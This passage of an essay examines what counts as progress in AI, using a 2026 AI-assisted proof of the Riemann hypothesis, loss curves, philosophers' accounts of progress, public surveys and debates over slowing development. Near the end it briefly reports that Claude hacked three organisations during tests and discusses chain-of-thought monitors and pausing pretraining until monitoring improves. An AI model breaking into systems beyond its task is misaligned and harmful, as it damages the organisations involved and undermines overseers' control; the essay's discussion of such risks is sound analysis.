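The Riemann proof has so far done little of this. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* observes that for most of the history of mathematics, convincing people that a result was true also meant explaining why, because only someone who followed the reasoning could check it. Lean can now check a proof without anyone following the reasoning, so a result can be verified without being explained.

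De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and deny that the code is a proof. They think a proof has to be intelligible, shareable, and a source of insight for people. But they also point out that the proofs mathematicians write are often full of gaps and small mistakes. It would be odd to call those proofs but refuse the word to an argument without gaps. Their complaint makes more sense as a claim about what mathematicians value. People who spent years on the problem still don't know why the hypothesis is true, which is what they wanted to learn.

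Dellsén's view is more moderate because he distinguishes between constituting progress and promoting it. The code is public, and researchers are already trying to turn it into explanations that specialists can read. If they succeed, the proof will have promoted a great deal of progress, and Dellsén allows that something that only promotes progress can contribute more than something that constitutes it. Specialists may have plenty to learn from the proof. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said that an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined many ideas that people had already toyed with. Alpöge and Claude's proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

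Still, it seems too harsh to say that nothing had improved by the evening of 21 November. Bird makes a similar objection, using the discovery of X-rays in 1895 as his example. Few people would deny that the discovery was progress, even though it didn't tell anyone what X-rays depended on.

Bird's and Dellsén's accounts would differ most clearly if somebody found a 40-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis a few years after the 2026 proof. On Bird's knowledge account, the main progress would have come in 2026, because mathematicians would already know that the hypothesis was true when the short proof appeared. On Dellsén's account, most of the progress would come with the short proof. Bird could reply that the short proof also adds knowledge of why the hypothesis holds, since he regards understanding as a kind of knowledge. That would bring the two views close together, and it would also mean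 that the more interesting knowledge came with the short proof.

Dellsén requires the information to be public, so he doesn't count a result as scientific progress while its discoverers keep it secret. He thinks a good account of progress shouldn't encourage secrecy. By this standard, a company that lowers its model's loss with an unpublished method hasn't yet contributed to scientific progress, though it may profit from the method.

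### More problems solved

Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan thought that science progresses by solving problems. Laudan measured progress by adding up the problems a theory solves, weighted by their importance, and subtracting those it creates or leaves for its rivals to solve. A solution only has to count as one by the assumptions of the researchers working on the problem, even if it isn't true.

This last feature has drawn the most criticism. Medieval doctors believed that bloodletting cured most diseases and devised theories to explain why. By Laudan's measure those theories were progress at the time, even though bloodletting doesn't cure most diseases. Bird gives the example of Nicole Oresme, a fourteenth-century scholar who believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If Oresme's colleagues had explained how, they would have solved a problem about something that never happens. A proof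 that has passed Lean can't contain this kind of error.

Laudan would clearly count the solution of the Riemann hypothesis as progress, because it was the outstanding problem of its field. *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* describes it as the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September.

But such problems are hard to add up. An astronomer who uses Newton's mechanics to work out the orbit of Mars could be said to have solved one problem, or infinitely many, one for each moment at which someone might ask where Mars is. A company could inflate its total by splitting a large problem into a thousand small ones. The total would be meaningful only if mathematicians agreed on how much each problem mattered, and Laudan's critics doubt that anyone can assign such weights.

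Shan (2022), in *The Functional Approach*, defines progress by usefulness rather than by counting. On this account, science progresses when scientists propose more useful *exemplary practices*, which are particular ways of posing and solving problems. A practice is useful when others can repeat it, when it gives them a reliable way to solve further problems, and when it raises new problems in several fields. Shan's main example is Gregor Mendel's work on peas. The biologists who took it up around 1900 disagreed about how to state Mendel's laws, but they all adopted his way of crossing plants and counting the results.

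If Shan is right, the most important thing about the autumn of 2026 may be a method rather than any single theorem. A person chooses a direction, a model generates arguments, many of them wrong, and Lean rejects the ones that fail. People have used this method on one problem after another, and it has also crossed between fields, since Lean began as a tool for checking that software worked as intended.

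Dellsén objects that Shan's standard is too demanding. Physicists in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries kept applying Newton's mechanics to new phenomena and learned something each time, though none of these applications needed a new practice. Similarly, if mathematicians proved a hundred great theorems with a model and Lean, Shan's standard might count the first as progress but wrongly exclude the hundredth, even if it were the Riemann hypothesis.

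### The results and the curve

None of these philosophers would need to know the model's loss to judge the proof. The theorem would be just as true and just as hard to understand if the company that built the model had never measured loss. Mathematicians would have had nothing to argue about if loss had fallen to 0.76 without producing a new theorem. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) bases his prediction on what Alpöge and Claude proved. He expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans at perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

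The curve is useful for a different purpose. It is an indicator, and Pachocki uses it to guess when the next breakthrough might come. As an achievement in its own right, a fall in loss does rather poorly on most of these accounts:

| Account | Is a fall in loss progress in itself? |
|---|---|
| More truth (Niiniluoto) | Only on the narrow question of what comes next in a text |
| More knowledge (Bird) | Slightly, since people learn that a better predictor is possible |
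| More understanding (Dellsén) | Not unless somebody publishes an explanation of it |
| More problems solved (Laudan) | Yes, if researchers regard high loss as an important problem |
| More useful practices (Shan) | Yes, if it comes from a new method that others can repeat and build on |

Laudan's yes comes cheaply, because on his account researchers decide for themselves which problems matter.

### Methods and machines

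Some philosophers think these accounts undervalue tools. Bakshi, in *on scientific progress*, points out that about 80 of the 100 most-cited scientific papers are purely about methods or techniques. The most cited describes a way to measure the protein in a solution and has about 85 times as many citations as Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity. Citations are a crude guide, but they suggest that scientists value good methods highly. On accounts based on truth, knowledge or understanding, a method can usually only promote progress, not constitute it. Bakshi rejects this distinction and proposes judging a development by the difference it makes to the current state of science.

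Bakshi applies this to equipment as well as to ideas. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, steers its beams with superconducting magnets, whose strength limits the energy the beams can reach. Physicists could not have detected the Higgs boson in 2012 without these magnets. Engineers had known for decades how to make magnets of this type, so building them created little new knowledge, but Bakshi still counts it as scientific progress.

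Bakshi's idea is probably the best philosophical support that the compute curve will get. If building magnets can be progress, then perhaps building a data centre can be too, and a curve of rising compute would record progress directly. But the magnets impress people because they helped to find the Higgs boson. A data centre used only to train a failed model would also make a difference to the current state of things, mostly by using electricity. Extending Bakshi's idea to compute would therefore require saying which differences are improvements, and compute figures don't show that.

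### What space scientists say about AI

In *Learning Curves in Orbit*, Stuart and Winters asked scientists what AI was doing for them, without defining progress in advance. Winters interviewed 25 people who worked in space research: eight project managers, seven permanent researchers, four postdoctoral researchers and six graduate students. Each interview lasted 45 to 90 minutes, and five people gave follow-up interviews. Stuart and Winters asked what was good or bad about recent developments rather than asking for opinions about scientific progress in general. They then grouped the answers by theme and looked for a shared idea of what made AI worth using.

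The scientists talked mostly about specific problems. One manager's team had trained an AI system to spot early signs of an eye condition that astronauts develop on long missions, using retinal photographs from a phone camera. The system had been used in space once and worked. Another manager was looking for software to help a solar-powered lunar rover stay out of the shade, since a rover stuck there may not survive the Moon's fourteen-day night. This manager had just sat through a sales pitch about neural networks, had wanted to know what problem they were supposed to solve, and said that a clever spreadsheet is sometimes enough.

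They also valued AI for improving their general abilities, even when they had no particular problem in mind. One researcher said AI stretched the imagination of people with some practice in using it, but could dull the imagination of those without such practice. AI was disappointing in another project. A postdoctoral researcher had hoped to learn how dark matter is distributed near the centre of the galaxy by fitting flexible models to the orbits of stars. Tests with artificial data showed that the models would need far more precise measurements than anyone could make in the foreseeable future. Even with 20 more years of observations and somewhat better instruments, the results looked less promising than the team had hoped.

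Hardly anyone mentioned truth, knowledge or understanding, and they did not complain about *opacity*, the difficulty of seeing how an AI system reaches its results, which philosophers of AI discuss constantly. Stuart and Winters think this is because space scientists can usually test the results by other means. If a program suggests a lighter design for a component, engineers, who mostly need the component to work, can build it, weigh it and see whether it holds. Lean provides a similar test for the Riemann proof, yet many mathematicians were unhappy, since they usually want to know why a theorem is true.

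Stuart and Winters use these interviews to develop a new account, on which science makes progress when scientific abilities improve. The abilities may belong to one person, a group, or people and instruments together. Their account helps with some awkward historical cases. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. But Joseph Priestley learned to make oxygen while working with that theory, and chemists kept the ability after they dropped the theory.

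The evidence for such a general account is thin. Twenty of the 25 people worked for the same organisation, and 11 of those were on one team. The quoted interviews with a legible date come from 2024, when AI models were much weaker. Stuart and Winters acknowledge that people who build spacecraft may talk about abilities because that is what their funders ask about. Even a perfect survey would show only what scientists value. Niiniluoto argues that this can't settle what they ought to value, since scientists disagree about what good science is and can be wrong about it.

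AI's curves are stronger evidence of progress when the standard is improved ability than under any other standard in this debate. If people and machines can have abilities jointly, a rising time horizon or a higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is fairly direct evidence of progress, provided that scientists can use the models for their work. A fall in loss is weaker evidence, because it is only a sign that abilities may have improved.

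But the account faces a new form of Kitcher's accounting problem. A research group that relies on AI may get better at finding planets while its members get worse at thinking up explanations themselves, and someone would have to decide whether the group was more able overall. The purpose of the abilities also matters. Heather Douglas, who defines scientific progress as a growing capacity to predict and control things, makes an exception for the capacity to destroy human beings. Stuart and Winters are willing to add ethical limits of this kind, so on their account, too, a more capable model isn't automatically progress.

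## Whose standard counts

Space scientists judged AI by what it enabled them to do, but a model that helps them may not help a translator or a patient. Anyone who judges AI by how much it helps people has to decide which people to ask, and what to do when their answers conflict.

### One metric for many communities

Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that a curve of rising performance may not record an improvement for everyone a model affects. Their argument has four steps:

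1. Every such curve depends on a metric, which is a scoring rule applied to a sample of data, so it reflects the people whose data the researchers sampled.
2. Larger datasets contain material from more communities.
3. Communities can disagree about what makes a model's output good.
4. So as datasets grow, so does the risk that a single metric misrepresents what some community wants.

The risk of conflict would grow with the number of communities. Suppose any two communities have a 1% chance of holding standards that no single metric can satisfy. Five communities form ten pairs, so the chance of at least one conflict is about 10%. Twenty communities form 190 pairs, and the chance rises to about 85%.

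Diaz and Madaio are more interested in cases where groups disagree about what a mistake is than in the usual complaint that AI is biased. Speech recognition programs, for example, make more mistakes with speakers of African-American Language, and everyone can agree that fewer mistakes would be better. But in studies that Diaz and Madaio cite, people from different demographic groups disagreed substantially about which messages were hate speech. A filter can't match all of their judgments, however much data its developers collect. In another study, millions of people in 233 countries and territories chose whom a self-driving car should kill in a crash, and their choices varied a lot between cultures.

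Diaz and Madaio also cite cases in which scale made models worse. Larger language models were more likely to produce toxic language and gave less truthful answers on one test. When researchers trained image models on a larger version of LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, the models became more likely to label Black people's faces as criminal. These failures are serious, but they are poor evidence of conflicting standards, since people from very different communities would object to them.

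The evidence is also limited because Diaz and Madaio gathered it from existing research and did not measure separate scaling curves for different communities. The second step fits products better than laboratory studies. Researchers who fit a scaling law usually test every model on the same text, so the number of communities in the test does not change as the training data grows. But when a company gains users in new countries, it has to satisfy more standards, even if its engineers still use the old metric.

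### Unequal gains

Later researchers have mostly tested a simpler claim, that scale helps some groups more than others. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out that an average over a test set can show a clean trend while hiding differences between groups. They trained 255 models, with compute budgets of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, to track how these differences change with scale.

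Whether a gap has widened can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a model's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.6 on one dialect and from 3.0 to 2.5 on another. The difference between the two losses shrinks from 1.0 to 0.9, but their ratio grows from 1.50 to 1.56.

The results so far are mixed. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a finding that larger models widened the gap between some varieties of English even when the amount of training data stayed the same. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that larger models were better at recognising and writing dialects, although nobody had labelled the dialects in their training text. Small models tended to assume a common dialect such as Standard American English. This worked well on short conversations, which often fit several dialects at once, so the small models' scores overstated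 their ability.

*Ticket-Bench* (2025), a test of AI agents in several languages, found that the largest GPT-OSS models and the largest of one type of Qwen3 model performed more evenly across languages than smaller ones did. But in three other families, including another type of Qwen3, performance became less even as the models grew.

The gap between groups can widen even when every group gains. These studies also apply the same measure to every group, so they don't test Diaz and Madaio's more radical claim that different groups may need different measures.

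### When nobody has to weigh anything

One reply to Diaz and Madaio is that some changes are improvements by almost everyone's standard. If a medical chatbot stops inventing drug doses, patients in both Lagos and Oslo are better off, whatever else they disagree about.

Economists and philosophers have an exact version of this idea. A new state *dominates* an old one if it is at least as good by every relevant standard and better by at least one. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the changes by each standard, and w₁, w₂ and so on the weights that somebody gives those standards, all above zero. The overall change is

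w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ.

If none of the changes is negative and at least one is positive, the weighted sum is positive whatever the weights, so people who disagree completely about the weights will still agree that things got better. They only need to rank the two states by each standard, not measure the changes. But if the new state is better by one standard and worse by another, which state is better overall depends on how much weight the gain gets relative to the loss.

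"Better by almost everyone's standard" is weaker than dominance, which fails if things got worse by even one standard. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 90% for speakers of standard English and from 60% to 62% for speakers of a dialect. Both groups gain, but the gap between them grows from 20 points to 28, so someone who values equality for its own sake can deny that the new model dominates the old one.

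If every standard counted, hardly anything would dominate. A better spam filter, for instance, is worse by spammers' standards. Most people would leave the spammers out, and Diaz and Madaio accept that some groups' values are toxic. But deciding which standards are relevant is itself a value judgment.

### Accountants and first-time filers

Suppose a tax office updates its public chatbot. The new version gets more answers right, but it writes in a more technical style, so fewer people find its answers clear. Accountants weight correctness at 75% and clarity at 25%. People filing their first tax return reverse those weights, because they can't use a correct answer they don't understand.

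| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70% | 82% |
| Clear answers | 80% | 72% |
| Accountants' rating | 72.5 | 79.5 |
| First-time filers' rating | 77.5 | 74.5 |

By their own standards, the accountants gain 7 points and the first-time filers lose 3. If the tax office counts the two groups equally, the average rating rises from 75 to 77. If it counts every person equally, and there are nine first-time filers for each accountant, the average falls from 77 to 75. Both methods sound fair, but the update is an improvement overall only if the accountants get more than 30% of the total weight.

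Diaz and Madaio suggest looking at the group for whom a model works worst, judged by that group's own values. The accountants gave the lowest rating before the update, 72.5, and the first-time filers gave the lowest after it, 74.5. This rule therefore favours the update, even though the first-time filers' rating fell and the rule was meant to protect people whom an average overlooks. All these calculations also assume that a point is worth the same on the accountants' rating as on the filers', which might not be true.

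Another option is to rank the standards instead of weighting them. In *Scientific Progress* (2023), the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom describes accounts that do this, so that any gain by a higher standard outweighs any loss by a lower one. If correctness came first, the tax office's update would be an improvement, but so would an update that got one more answer in a thousand right and made all the others unreadable.

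The easiest solution might be to change the program. If the engineers could restore clarity to 80% and keep the extra correct answers, the tax office wouldn't have to choose between the two groups.

Otherwise the tax office faces Kitcher's problem of weighing gains against losses. Choi quotes him asking, "How do you do the accounting?" Kitcher turned to local aims, but that doesn't avoid the question here, because the tax office's problem is already local.

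There may be no correct way to weigh gains against losses. Friedrich Hayek thought that trade brings material progress but arguably also a moral loss, because it increases inequality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gains and losses of such different kinds are often incommensurable. If so, the question "Is it better overall?" may sometimes have no answer, even when "Is it better for accountants?" has a clear one.

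### How people judge AI

Surveys give some idea of the standards people apply to AI. Americans are wary of the pace of AI development, according to the polling centre AP-NORC (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In its poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). An earlier Pew Research Center survey found much the same, with 63% saying too quickly and 2% too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

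A person can think that AI is developing too fast and still consider it progress. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI but very few want to stop it completely. Most think it can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs and that the country needs it to compete.

People also judge AI differently in different areas. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. But 57% expected good effects on medical research, according to the Miami Herald. An overall verdict has to combine these areas, and people seem to give the medical benefits too little weight to offset everything else.

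Some of this disagreement is about facts. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways too. A truck driver in Minnesota told AP that his main worry was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He might well change his mind if self-driving trucks never arrived.

AP-NORC's questions about priorities come closer to measuring weights. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats were more likely to stress the environment. Two people with different priorities could agree on every forecast about a new data centre and still disagree about whether to build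 it.

Opinion varies even more between countries. In an international survey by the Pew Research Center, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. No more than three in ten adults in any country were mainly excited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys by Ipsos and others in more than 30 countries, finds that Southeast Asia is consistently the most optimistic region and that North America and Europe have lower expectations and more scepticism. A company that asked only Americans what counts as progress in AI would probably get a gloomier answer than one that asked Southeast Asians.

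### Can a majority settle it?

Majorities can be wrong about what counts as progress. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, considers how to test whether an AI system makes good judgments about morality or art. A researcher could ask the public, consult respected experts or design a metric. Each method assumes that the chosen standard is right, which is what the test was supposed to find out.

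Prewitt concludes only that nobody can measure the answers to such questions from a neutral position, not that the questions are meaningless. The technology may also change the people who judge it. If people come to rely on AI for moral advice, their opinions will drift towards the advice they get. Tests that compare a model's answers with public opinion would then show rapid improvement, even if the model's judgment had stayed the same and people's had got worse.

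The philosopher Jesse Prinz makes a related point about moral progress. People who adopt new values naturally approve of them, so they may call the change progress when it was only a conversion. If a 2036 poll found that 80% of Americans were happy with the pace of AI, we couldn't tell from the poll alone whether they had seen that their fears were mistaken or had just got used to it.

### Are there objective standards?

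Rowbottom thinks there are no objective standards of scientific progress. He argues that a claim about what progress consists in is false if the speaker means a standard independent of anyone's preferences, but can be true if the speaker means one that particular people have imposed. He would usually rather drop the word "progress" and speak of "imposed standards or values". Applied to AI, this would change "AI is progressing" to something like "AI is improving by the standards of the people who build it", which is easier to check.

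One of Rowbottom's arguments comes from J. L. Mackie, who found the idea of objective values very strange. It is hard to say how such standards could have come to exist, or how anybody could learn what they are. Rowbottom adds that objective moral standards would at least explain why people feel so strongly that torturing kittens for fun is wrong. He doubts that anyone feels as strongly about a scientist who spends a career refining a flawed theory without questioning it, so objective standards of progress would have nothing similar to explain.

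Dellsén replies that Mackie's doubt applies equally to every value judgment. Someone who uses it to dismiss the claim that AI is progressing should also use it against the claim that AI is doing harm. As for the kittens, standards of progress aren't moral standards, so we shouldn't expect them to produce moral outrage. They might instead explain why people think a scientist who accepts an obviously flawed theory is doing the job badly.

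Dellsén also thinks objective standards could help explain what scientists do. Journals retract papers that contain fabricated data, and a natural explanation is that it's better for other scientists not to rely on them. Dellsén argues that "better by the standards of people like me" would be a poor substitute, because it doesn't explain why retraction is better regardless of whose standards are used.

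This last argument seems weaker than the first. Rowbottom could say that journals retract such papers because scientists share a standard, whether or not it is objective. But Dellsén is right that there is no special problem with progress, so people can't reject talk of AI progress as merely subjective while treating their own criticisms of AI as plain fact. His reply doesn't prove that objective standards exist, and he says the question is still open.

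### Kitcher's ideal conversation

Kitcher tries to give standards authority without assuming that anyone can look up the right ones. In 2001 he proposed the ideal of *well-ordered science*. Science is well ordered if a society's institutions choose what to investigate, how to investigate it and how to use the results the way ideal deliberators would. These deliberators represent the whole range of views in the society.

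In later work, Kitcher imagines a conversation among everyone a problem affects, in which they have all the relevant information and sympathise with one another. A solution is justified if they would all endorse it. In the tax office, the accountants would learn that first-time filers can't follow the new answers, and the filers would learn how often the old answers were wrong. They might agree on a third version, the technical answer with a plain summary on top. Discussion can therefore improve the options as well as the weights.

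An opinion poll is a poor substitute for such a conversation. People answer polls without hearing from each other, often with little information, and a poll of Americans leaves out everyone else American AI affects. But nobody has held the ideal conversation either, so anyone who claims to know how it would end may only be reporting their own opinion. Diaz and Madaio point out that practical methods for resolving conflicts of values were mostly designed for town halls, focus groups and workshops. It's unclear how they could work for a product with users worldwide.

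The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that people with unaccountable power often fail to see that there is a problem, and that better arguments rarely change their minds. She draws on the British campaign against slavery and the American civil rights movement to argue that protest and social movements can force people to reconsider. On her view, a translators' strike might reveal a harm from AI that a well-run consultation had missed.

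### Progress as a story told by the powerful

Some critics object to the idea of progress itself. Many Enlightenment thinkers judged all civilisations by the single standard of freedom, and considered societies with other values backward. Colonial powers could then describe conquest as bringing progress to the conquered. Samir Amin objected that this story presented the major achievements of history as European. Charles Larmore calls narratives of progress instruments of "self-congratulation".

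Amy Allen, in *The End of Progress* (2016), argues that reason is always entangled with power. If she is right, even Kitcher's conversation might favour whoever decides what counts as a reasonable argument. Allen recommends a kind of unlearning, in which people question the history behind their own point of view and become more modest about their moral certainties. Catherine Lu would go further and tell more tragic stories. She thinks these remind the powerful that they are vulnerable and the powerless that no oppressor is indestructible.

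There are signs of the same problem in AI, where a local standard can easily be mistaken for a universal one. Diaz and Madaio contrast the industry's talk of benefiting "all of humanity" with research on whose views the models reflect. One study found that large models' answers to survey questions were closest to the average answers of people in the United States, Canada and Australia. The people who rated models' answers during training also seemed to be mostly American, and may not have represented even the American public. Communities that rely on radio, or whose languages rarely appear online, may be missing from the training data. These findings date from 2023 or earlier, and developers may have done better since.

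Defenders of progress accept much of this history. Allen Buchanan, Russell Powell and Rainer Forst still argue that people need some standard, because otherwise they couldn't call even the abolition of slavery an improvement. The critics seem to need one too, since they think the world would be better without colonialism.

Dale Jamieson suggests starting from clear cases, such as the end of slavery and the reduction of poverty, which count as progress under very different moral theories. This resembles the argument from dominance, with moral theories in place of communities. Jamieson admits that his list may still reflect the liberal culture he lives in. People who value hierarchy or a warrior's way of life would count as backward by that list.

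These defenders mean progress in a modest, local sense, while the critics are attacking a more sweeping idea. By the local standard, a company could fairly claim progress if its program helped the patients of one clinic and those patients agreed that it had. To claim progress for humanity, the company would also have to find out how the program affected people outside the clinic, and justify the weight it gave to anyone who ended up worse off.

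## Whether more capability is good in general

A company that wants to claim progress for humanity might try to avoid weighing gains against losses. People want different things, but better tools help almost all of them get more of what they want. A model that writes good programs, for example, can help a hospital, a choir or a chess club. Perhaps, then, people can agree that more capability is good even if they value different things.

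If that were right, it would supply a bridging premise for nearly every standard. The philosopher John Rawls thought of income and wealth similarly, as things a rational person wants whatever else they want. Capability looks like an even better candidate, because people can use it to earn money and to do things that money can't yet buy, such as curing a disease that currently has no cure.

### The case for more capability

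The economist Friedrich Hayek had what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "common sense" account of progress, in which institutions such as trade improve when they satisfy human desires better or help people reach their goals more effectively. This account doesn't require anyone to say which desires are right.

In *The Common Sense of Progress*, Hayek (1960) explained how gains for a few become gains for many. Rich people bought the first cars, refrigerators and plane tickets, and so paid for the experiments that later made these things affordable for the relatively poor. Poorer countries likewise receive for free the knowledge that cost leading countries a great deal to acquire. Hayek concluded that every hope of reducing poverty or improving health and education depends on continued progress, and that stopping progress for those in the lead would soon stop it for everyone.

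History strongly supports this argument. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before age five, and today fewer than one in 25 do. Global life expectancy was about 32 years in 1900 and is now over 70. Richer societies could afford clean water, vaccines and more food, and parents with almost any values want their children to live.

AI has followed Hayek's pattern in at least one respect. A few customers paid very high prices for GPT-4.5, and within months OpenAI was selling a much cheaper model that was about as good for many purposes.

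Writers in *progress studies*, a movement that studies what causes progress and how to get more of it, make a similar case. In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, Crawford holds that science, technology and industry are good because they ultimately promote human well-being, rather than for their own sake. In Big Think's *How innovation reshaped human life in just a few generations*, he says that progress happens through choice and effort, not automatically, and that people have to believe in it first.

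Some leading AI developers are just as hopeful. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls suggesting that AI could bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development and peace. He has a commercial interest in this forecast, but the essay is mostly about risks. Quartz quotes him as saying that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether our institutions are mature enough to wield it.

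Hayek was less sure of the conclusion than this summary suggests. In passages that Graber (2010) quotes from the same chapter, Hayek says that our wishes change as we progress, so it is questionable whether calling the new state "better" has a clear meaning. Suppose a man can satisfy 60 of his 100 wants, and a generation later his son can satisfy 90 of 180. The son satisfies more wants but a smaller share of them. Hayek thought we probably can't say who is better off, and that it doesn't matter, because what counts is the successful striving. He called progress "movement for movement's sake", which Graber finds a rather stoic view. This view gives very little support to the claim that progress makes us better off.

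### Good tools and bad ends

A tool that can be used for almost any purpose can also be used for bad ones. Making everyone more capable often does more good than harm, but the usual argument for this, that most people have decent aims, is not enough on its own to establish it.

Whether more capability helps depends on how fast the largest harms grow compared with the ordinary benefits. Suppose a program saves each of 999 honest users $100 and helps one fraudster steal $50,000. The honest users save $99,900 in total, so the program does more good than harm even if the fraudster's gain counts for nothing. A more capable version saves each honest user $200 but lets the fraudster steal $500,000. The savings are now $199,800 and the theft is more than twice as large, although the users and their aims are the same.

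People who think more capability is good in general can answer that the bank will also have the new program and will use it to detect fraud. This is a good answer where defence keeps up with attack.

What is good for each person can also differ from what is good for everyone. Each shop in the earlier example was right to want a better logo, but once all of them had one, none had an advantage. Some people see AI itself as this kind of competition. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". If winning were all that mattered, making the United States and China both twice as capable would leave neither better off. But much of what people want from AI isn't competitive. For example, a cancer patient loses nothing when a patient in another country also gets the cure.

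The argument also assumes that somebody controls the tool, since an ability that people can't direct is hardly a means to their ends. An AI agent, unlike a hammer, can take steps its user never asked for. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026 in which models broke into real organisations during tests. Anthropic, for example, reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.

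Optimists reply that people can learn to control more capable AI. Goertzel, who has worked for decades on AI with human-level generality, thinks it is now close but calls the thesis that it will kill everyone "extremely incorrect" (*The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, 2026). Amodei also believes that developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. So the case for more capability also depends on people being able to control AI, and experts disagree sharply about whether they can.

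### Who gains and who takes the risk

A new technology often benefits some people and harms others. Hayek acknowledged that most people don't choose to take part in progress, and that to some it may seem "a curse rather than a blessing". His example was peasants in remote mountain valleys who cherish a way of life that industry is ending. He replied that they owe that way of life to earlier innovators, who fenced in the land of nomads, and that the nomads probably complained just as much.

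This shows that change has always had losers, but not that they should accept it. Hayek's better reply is that gains spread with time, but some people can't wait that long. A translator who loses her work at 60 may never benefit, even if her grandchildren do.

The people who gain from AI could compensate those who lose. In the town with three translators, the clients saved $7,500 a month and two translators lost $3,000 between them, so the clients could have covered the whole loss and kept $4,500. But introducing a translation program doesn't ensure that they pay. Hayek opposed large-scale redistribution because he thought it would slow down the leaders and eventually hurt the people behind them. Someone who accepts his argument for growth but rejects his argument against redistribution can still consider AI a form of progress, provided the losers are compensated.

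In The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports independent auditors but also wants companies to speed up the spread of AI's benefits across countries and communities. Companies can share benefits this way, but compensating people for risks is much harder. If an AI-designed disease broke out in a country that had gained little from AI, the people it killed could not be paid afterwards.

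### Mistakes that people can't undo

Hayek thought that nobody could predict the results of progress, since it consists in discovering what we don't yet know, and that human reason advances by finding out where it has been wrong. That is a strong argument for letting people experiment, but only if they can correct their mistakes. A company can withdraw a bad chatbot within minutes, but it can't recall a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded, and a mistake that kills everyone would leave nobody to learn from it.

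In an interview quoted in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei described the choice as one between 10% economic growth and 9% growth with insurance against the risks. After ten years, an economy growing at 10% a year is 2.59 times its original size, and one growing at 9% is 2.37 times, or about 9% smaller. The slower economy reaches 2.59 times its original size about a year later. Judged only by expected income in the tenth year, the insurance is worth buying if it removes more than about a 9% chance of losing everything.

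The threshold falls if later years count too. A comment on the interview cites Paul Christiano's 2014 argument that material progress has limits and must stop long before human history ends. If he is right, faster growth mostly means reaching the limit earlier, while a catastrophe would prevent everything that might have come afterwards. People who care mainly about those alive today will find this less convincing.

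Delay can also do irreversible harm. If a cure arrives a year late, patients it could have saved die in the meantime. A fair comparison of waiting with moving faster has to count those deaths.

Critics of a slowdown also point to earlier warnings that came to nothing. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) cites OpenAI's decision in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, to hold back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of fake news and spam. GPT-2 looks primitive now, and later models have been useful in medicine and mathematics. This is a fair reason to ask for evidence behind each new warning, but it is weak evidence about models that can break into companies' computer systems, which GPT-2 couldn't do.

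### One curve and several policies

OpenAI's loss curve is a good test of the all-purpose argument because Pachocki, who published it, wants to limit how far it falls. His essay for OpenAI uses falling loss as the main measure of progress. He wants developers to say in advance what they must achieve before crossing the first limit. One example he gives is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitors*, which check the reasoning a model writes out for signs of misbehaviour. He also wants developers to have agreed on how to test the case for a model's safety by the time anyone first uses it.

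This proposal would make no sense if more capability were always good. Pachocki's reason for it is that AI will also speed up work on alignment and monitoring, but probably not by enough to keep pace with pretraining. On this view, the value of a further fall in loss depends on how well people can monitor the resulting model, so the same fall could be bad in 2027 but good in 2029 if monitoring has improved by then.

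A cap on loss would also leave a lot of room for improvement. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as the best scores for open-weight reasoning models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of AI progress. AI models would then still improve by about a year's worth of progress at the old pace if developers needed two years to reach the monitoring milestone.

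On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work wasn't satisfactory by then. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development entirely. He thinks AI has great benefits and developers can build it safely, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

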